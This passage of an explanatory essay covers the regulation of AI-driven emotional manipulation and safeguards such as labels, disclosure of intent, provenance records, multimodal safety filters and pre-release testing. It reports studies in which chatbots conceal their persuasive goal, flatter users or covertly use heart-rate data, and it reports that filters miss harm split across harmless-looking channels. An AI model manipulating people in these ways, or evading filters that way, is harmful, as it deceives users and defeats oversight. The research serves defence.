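Removing the requirement of significant harm would let the law cover the gloomy feed, but a ban on using AI to lower people's mood would also cover a generated requiem, a tragedy and a documentary about a massacre. Officials would have to decide how much sadness a work of art could justifiably cause. Established studios could pay lawyers to argue about it, while a student making a film about her grandmother's death might give up.

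Therapy would suffer too. Under the iso-principle, a session for a sad patient would start with sad music, so the first few minutes could look harmful in isolation. The Act leaves room for such work. The European Commission accepts even subliminal techniques in psychological treatment if the patient explicitly consents and the therapist follows the law and medical standards. It also considers temporary distress acceptable when a chatbot helps someone quit smoking.

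The danger is greatest in politics, because governments would be judging their opponents' emotional appeals. Fear and anger are sometimes appropriate, and fear may even have made viewers in Brader's experiment more thoughtful. China's draft rules would combine protection with censorship, banning emotional manipulation but also content that harms the nation's honour or spreads rumours that disrupt social order.

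Broad protections for children can also backfire. In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill to restrict companion chatbots for minors, arguing that it could unintentionally ban them from using conversational AI altogether. Supporters could reply that the bill would have given companies a reason to build safer products, but Newsom's objection is a fair one to rules that require a company to rule out every foreseeable harm.

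These are good arguments against banning kinds of emotion, but weaker ones against banning particular ways of exploiting emotion. Legislators could ban companies from secretly inferring someone's mood and using it to time a sale, whether or not the buyer ends up in debt. That would prohibit the jacket advertisement but still allow the requiem, the therapist's playlist and an opposition party's angry broadcast.

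## Which safeguards reduce the risk?

In most experiments, an AI label changes what people think of a work more than what they feel or decide. The EU's disclosure duties rest on the idea that people can protect themselves better once they know AI made something. Telling people what the sender wants from them has worked better than labels, though the best evidence for that comes from text chatbots.

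### AI labels on music

*Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, a review of 18 studies, concludes that labels about a work's origin affect judgments of the work more consistently than they affect immediate emotional or bodily responses. To isolate a label's effect, researchers have to play everyone the same recording and change only what they say about its origin. The review separates these experiments from comparisons of AI music with human music, where the recordings differ too.

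In *Moral echoes*, Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2026) played three songs with Norwegian lyrics to 400 English speakers, who wouldn't understand the words. Half read that a human musician had made the songs, and half read that an AI model had. The other rows in the table come from the review.

| Music | Listeners | Opinion of the work with an AI label | Emotion with an AI label |
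|---|---|---|---|
| Classical piano | 120 | Lower liking and quality | Less positive, with little or no change in arousal |
| Music with a stated AI or human origin | 50 and 372 | Lower appreciation | Less intense |
| AI-generated pop | 64 | Mostly unchanged | More positive |
| Songs in Norwegian | 400 | No significant change | No significant change |

Genre may explain some of the disagreement. In other experiments in the review, an AI label made people like classical excerpts less but had no consistent effect on electronic music, perhaps because listeners already expect a machine to be involved in it.

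Listeners to the Norwegian songs rated how moved they felt from 0 to 100. When the musician was described neutrally, the AI label lowered the average rating by 4.3 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a drop of 10.4 points to a rise of 1.8, so the result doesn't rule out a modest weakening of feeling. Reading about a musician's immoral behaviour, such as bullying aspiring artists, lowered the same rating by 6.6 points. Learning how a musician has behaved may affect listeners' feelings more than learning that the music was made by AI.

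Labels had a much larger effect on social media posts. Sørensen's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* reports two Copenhagen Business School experiments with almost 700 people. Labelling posts as AI-generated cut emotional engagement by about 46 percentage points for emotional posts and 27 for informative ones. When posts were labelled as only enhanced by AI, the drops were 24 and 13 points. Michael Wessel, one of the researchers, explains that people use social media to connect with other people. An influencer's sunset post is less appealing if nobody was there to see the sunset, and viewers of the charity's flood film might respond less to the invented child for the same reason.

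### AI labels on persuasive pictures and video

Advertisers worry that labels will make their videos less effective. TV Technology's *Study* reports that the research company MediaScience showed 900 Americans video advertisements with one of four AI labels or none. The labels made viewers more aware that the advertisement was AI-generated, but didn't significantly change which brand they chose, how much they liked the advertisement or what they thought of the brand. This should reassure advertisers, but it also suggests that labels do little to protect viewers. MediaScience has developed its own AI video platform, so it has an interest in the result.

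A label can even hold people's attention. *AI-Generated Content Disclosure and Prolonged Short-Video Engagement* found that young TikTok users were more willing to keep watching a realistic video when it was labelled as AI-generated. The researchers attribute this to curiosity. Only 17.3 per cent of people in an earlier test had recognised the video as AI-generated, so the label gave most viewers new information.

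Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether people can disregard a video they know is fake. In one experiment, Americans watched a fictional official, John Carter, appear to admit taking a bribe. Some saw a deepfake and others saw a real recording of an actor. Each participant first received either no warning, a general reminder that deepfakes exist, or a specific warning that this video was a deepfake. After watching, they rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty).

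| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Real recording | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |

A comparison group, for whom slot-machine noise covered the confession, averaged −0.29. Against that baseline, the specific warning removed about 60 per cent of the deepfake's effect. Viewers who had been warned and believed the video was fake still averaged 0.43. The general warning made people doubt the real recording too, and Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against general warnings.

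Each group had only 34 to 48 people. Since Carter was fictional, some viewers may also have treated the confession as part of the story. Still, the result supports the Arizona judges who doubted that a disclaimer could fix the problem with the Pelkey video.

For the charity, the most relevant evidence comes from still pictures. In *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action*, people felt more pressured by disaster images with an AI label than by images they took for photographs, and they trusted the source less. People who felt pressured tended to resist and were less willing to make sacrifices for the climate. Those who only suspected that AI had made an image reacted in much the same way, so a charity may not avoid these reactions by leaving out the label.

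These labels did reduce the images' influence, but that doesn't always protect people. A viewer who gives nothing because he resents the invented child may be ignoring a real flood. A good safeguard would help people discount what is misleading in a film without dismissing what is true.

### Telling people what the sender wants

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared an AI label with a disclosure of intent. They had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. One group saw no disclosure, another saw a prominent AI label, and the third saw the label plus the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and an order to conceal its goal.

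Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a disclosure, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 with the instructions. Before the experiment, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr decided to treat any effect of the label smaller than 3.7 points as negligible, and the result fell within that limit. This is stronger evidence that the label made little difference than failing to find a significant difference would be.

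The label probably failed because almost all participants already knew they had talked to an AI (at least 98 per cent in every group). A label could have more effect on viewers of a realistic film, who may not know that AI made it. But *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found that labels did not significantly change how persuasive written policy messages were either, although nearly 95 per cent of the people who saw the AI label believed it.

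The charity could adapt the fuller disclosure by opening the film with "We chose this music and invented this child to make you feel pity and donate." This disclosure might not halve the film's effect. Participants in the chatbot experiment learned that someone had told the chatbot to hide its purpose, which may have put them off more than the purpose itself, whereas viewers already know that a charity appeal is meant to raise money. Participants who knew the chatbot's instructions also argued back more, which viewers can't do with a film.

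Disclosure doesn't always weaken a pleasant feeling. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people on a chatbot that flatters its users. Explicit warnings about the flattery slightly lowered trust in the chatbot, but didn't significantly reduce how understood and cared for people felt. The lonely man might likewise recognise that a jacket advertisement is using his loneliness and still enjoy the warmth of the friends in it.

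### Provenance records

Platforms need a way to know which files to label. Software or a camera can attach Content Credentials to a file, a record of which device captured it, which program edited it or which AI system generated it. The software signs this record cryptographically and ties it to the file, so later changes to either are detectable.

The C2PA (2025), the industry coalition that oversees the standard, explains that a valid credential shows the record is well formed and free from tampering, but not that it is true. The history can also have gaps, because someone may edit a file without updating its record. If another person then signs a new credential, viewers have to decide whether they trust that person.

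Most large platforms remove these records when they compress uploaded files, though they may first use them to add their own labels, according to the marketing company Makeinfluence. The company cites a June 2026 analysis in which the think tank RAND considers it unrealistic to expect every service between the camera and the viewer to preserve the record.

Indicator's March 2026 audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, tested platforms' labelling by posting more than 200 AI-generated images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Results also varied by generator. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything from OpenAI's models, according to *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, by the standards body IPTC. YouTube announced more prominent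 labels in May 2026, so its results may since have improved.

Because labelling has so many gaps, viewers can learn almost nothing from a missing label. Even a complete record wouldn't show what the sender wanted people to feel. It could show that AI composed the charity's piano music, but not whether the charity wanted to evoke pity or guilt, or whom it planned to target. A film crew could also make the jacket advertisement with human actors and musicians, and a record showing that no AI was used wouldn't protect the lonely man. If a sender added the intended emotion to the record, the signature would verify only who made that statement, not whether it was true.

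### Checking the combination

Another safeguard is a filter that blocks harmful requests before a model generates anything. If the filter checks text, music and video separately, it can miss harm that comes only from their combination. In the loan advertisement, a father planning a birthday party, slow piano music and a sentence about easy repayments are each harmless, but together they could persuade a man who can't pay his rent that borrowing will make him a good father.

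Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *MULTI2AV-SAFETY*, tested how generators and filters handle combinations of text, images, sound and video. They wrote 11,024 harmful requests covering all 11 ways to combine two or more of these. In 1,450 of the requests, every part was harmless by itself. Three experts judged the 32,592 resulting videos because automated judges often disagreed and sometimes missed harm that came from picture and sound together.

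The four generators produced the harmful content at rates ranging from 34 per cent for Seedance 2.0, a commercial service with its own safeguards, to 92 per cent for LTX-2, an open model. Two filters that could examine every channel caught 61 and 72 per cent of the requests. When Jiang and colleagues kept one harmful part the same and added harmless channels around it, the filters' detection rates fell from 79 to 60 per cent and from 73 to 56 per cent.

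Their own filter, PerceptGuard, learns to score each part of a request and the combination. When the parts are harmless but the combination is harmful, training penalises the filter unless the combination scores at least 0.2 higher than the highest-scoring part. For example, if the picture scores 0.1 and the music 0.2, the combination should score at least 0.4, and a score of 0.25 would bring a penalty of 0.15. PerceptGuard caught 86 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 8.6 per cent of 550 harmless ones. The same team designed the filter and the test, so an outside test would be more convincing.

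The benchmark covers violence, sexual content, illegal activities, hate and politically sensitive material, but not emotional harm. The loan advertisement fits none of its categories. A filter for emotional harm would also need information about who will see the video and when. The birthday party is harmless to someone who can afford the loan, and analyzing the video can't show whether the viewer is behind on his rent.

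### Limits on what a system may do

Designers can also limit how a system uses people's emotions, for example by letting users choose the mood it aims for. The study aid Whisper does this, though its designers had no user data when they described it. This control wouldn't necessarily weaken the emotional effect, but the system would steer users toward a feeling they want.

Visible controls would let people change a system's emotional goal or turn it off. MoodSmith's controls helped video makers produce a more consistent mood, but that doesn't show whether controls protect viewers. TikTok is testing tools that let users choose how much AI-generated content they see, according to Sørensen. A mood control would be more useful to someone whose feed keeps making her anxious, whether or not AI made the videos.

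A company could limit how far its system optimises for emotional reactions. A small penalty for upsetting the tense woman didn't stop the system that maximised watch time from choosing the flood report. A firm rule could instead exclude any clip that would take her further from her goal than she already is. She starts at a distance, D, of 1.64, so the rule excludes the flood report at 2.44. But it allows the dance music at 1.22, and a system that maximises watch time will choose that over the river, so she still won't get what she asked for. The rule also depends on the system's estimates of her mood, which may be wrong.

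Companies could also refuse to use signs of distress to sell things. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the risk. In the study, 24 people in virtual reality headsets talked to a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the chatbot secretly or openly received heart-rate and pupil data, with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone.

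While the sensing was secret, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the sensing data and 2.33 when it didn't. Across the secret and open conversations, people's opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 with sensing and 12 of 46 without. Once people knew about the sensing, it mostly stopped raising the persuasiveness ratings, but there was no clear evidence that it changed their opinions any less. People were always told halfway through, so tiredness or practice could also explain the change in ratings.

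The experiment is small, and it can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the instructions to adapt. Giving the chatbot another person's heart rate with the same instructions would help separate them. Even so, a promise not to use bodily signals looks safer than a notice that the system uses them. Wei and colleagues recommend letting people inspect how a system adapts to their bodies and offering a mode without sensing.

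There is better evidence for giving people an easy way to stop. In the experiment with AI companions, people left much sooner after a friendly goodbye than after a hint that there was more to say, so replacing the hint with a goodbye would make leaving easier. The equivalent for video might be a feed that ends when the user says she is finished, instead of playing another clip.

### A test before release

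A company could combine these lessons in a test of a film or adaptive system before releasing it. For the charity's film, the test could work like this:

1. Independent researchers recruit adults, warn them that the film may upset them, and exclude anyone who has recently lived through a flood or lost a relative. Participants agree that the researchers may withhold the film's emotional goal until the end.
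2. The researchers randomly show each person the finished film, a plain version or an unrelated film. The plain version gives the same facts in a neutral voice, without music or the invented child.
3. Everyone decides how much of a £10 bonus to donate, much as participants in Google DeepMind's manipulation study could give up part of their payment.
4. Participants rate their own pity, guilt, hope and distress separately from the emotions they think the film expressed. A random half skip these questions, because answering them could change how people feel later.
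5. The researchers explain which feelings the charity wanted and how it tried to produce them. Participants can then change their donation in either direction or withdraw their data.
6. A month later, the researchers ask whether people would make the same decision again.

Fleckenstein and colleagues used a similar approach to consent. They disguised the purpose of their experiment, revealed it at the end and let people withdraw, but nobody withdrew. Their questionnaire, the GEMS-9, measures nine feelings that music produces, including sadness and tension. The charity's researchers would have to add pity and guilt to it.

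Regret is important because a large donation could mean either that the film helped the donor see what matters or that it pressured him. If he still stands by the gift after learning how the film worked, the first explanation is more plausible. Some people regret any decision, so the researchers should compare regret after the finished film with regret after the plain one.

The charity should decide beforehand what result would prevent release. It might release the film only if there is good evidence that it raises the share of people who regret their decision by less than five percentage points. If one in ten people would regret their decision after either version, the researchers would need about 450 follow-up answers per group to have an 80 per cent chance of showing this with a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level.

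Participants should also be able to leave the test at any time with full pay, and the test needs a rule for stopping early. An independent monitor could halt it if five of the first 100 viewers of the finished film were still seriously distressed the next day. This rule would stop the test by mistake about 5 per cent of the time if the true rate of such distress were 2 per cent, and would stop it about 91 per cent of the time if the rate were 8 per cent. These thresholds are only examples, and a film for children would need stricter ones.

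An adaptive system needs a further comparison because each viewer may see something different. One group could receive content based on their own reactions, and another content based on someone else's. The researchers should keep every version and examine the people who felt worst, since a few viewers made miserable by the system may barely change the average. They should also repeat the test when the company changes the model or its goal.

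Passing the test would be weaker evidence that the film is safe for people the researchers had to exclude. A film that willing adults watch without regret could still hurt someone whose house flooded last week, so the charity should not use the result to justify targeting her.
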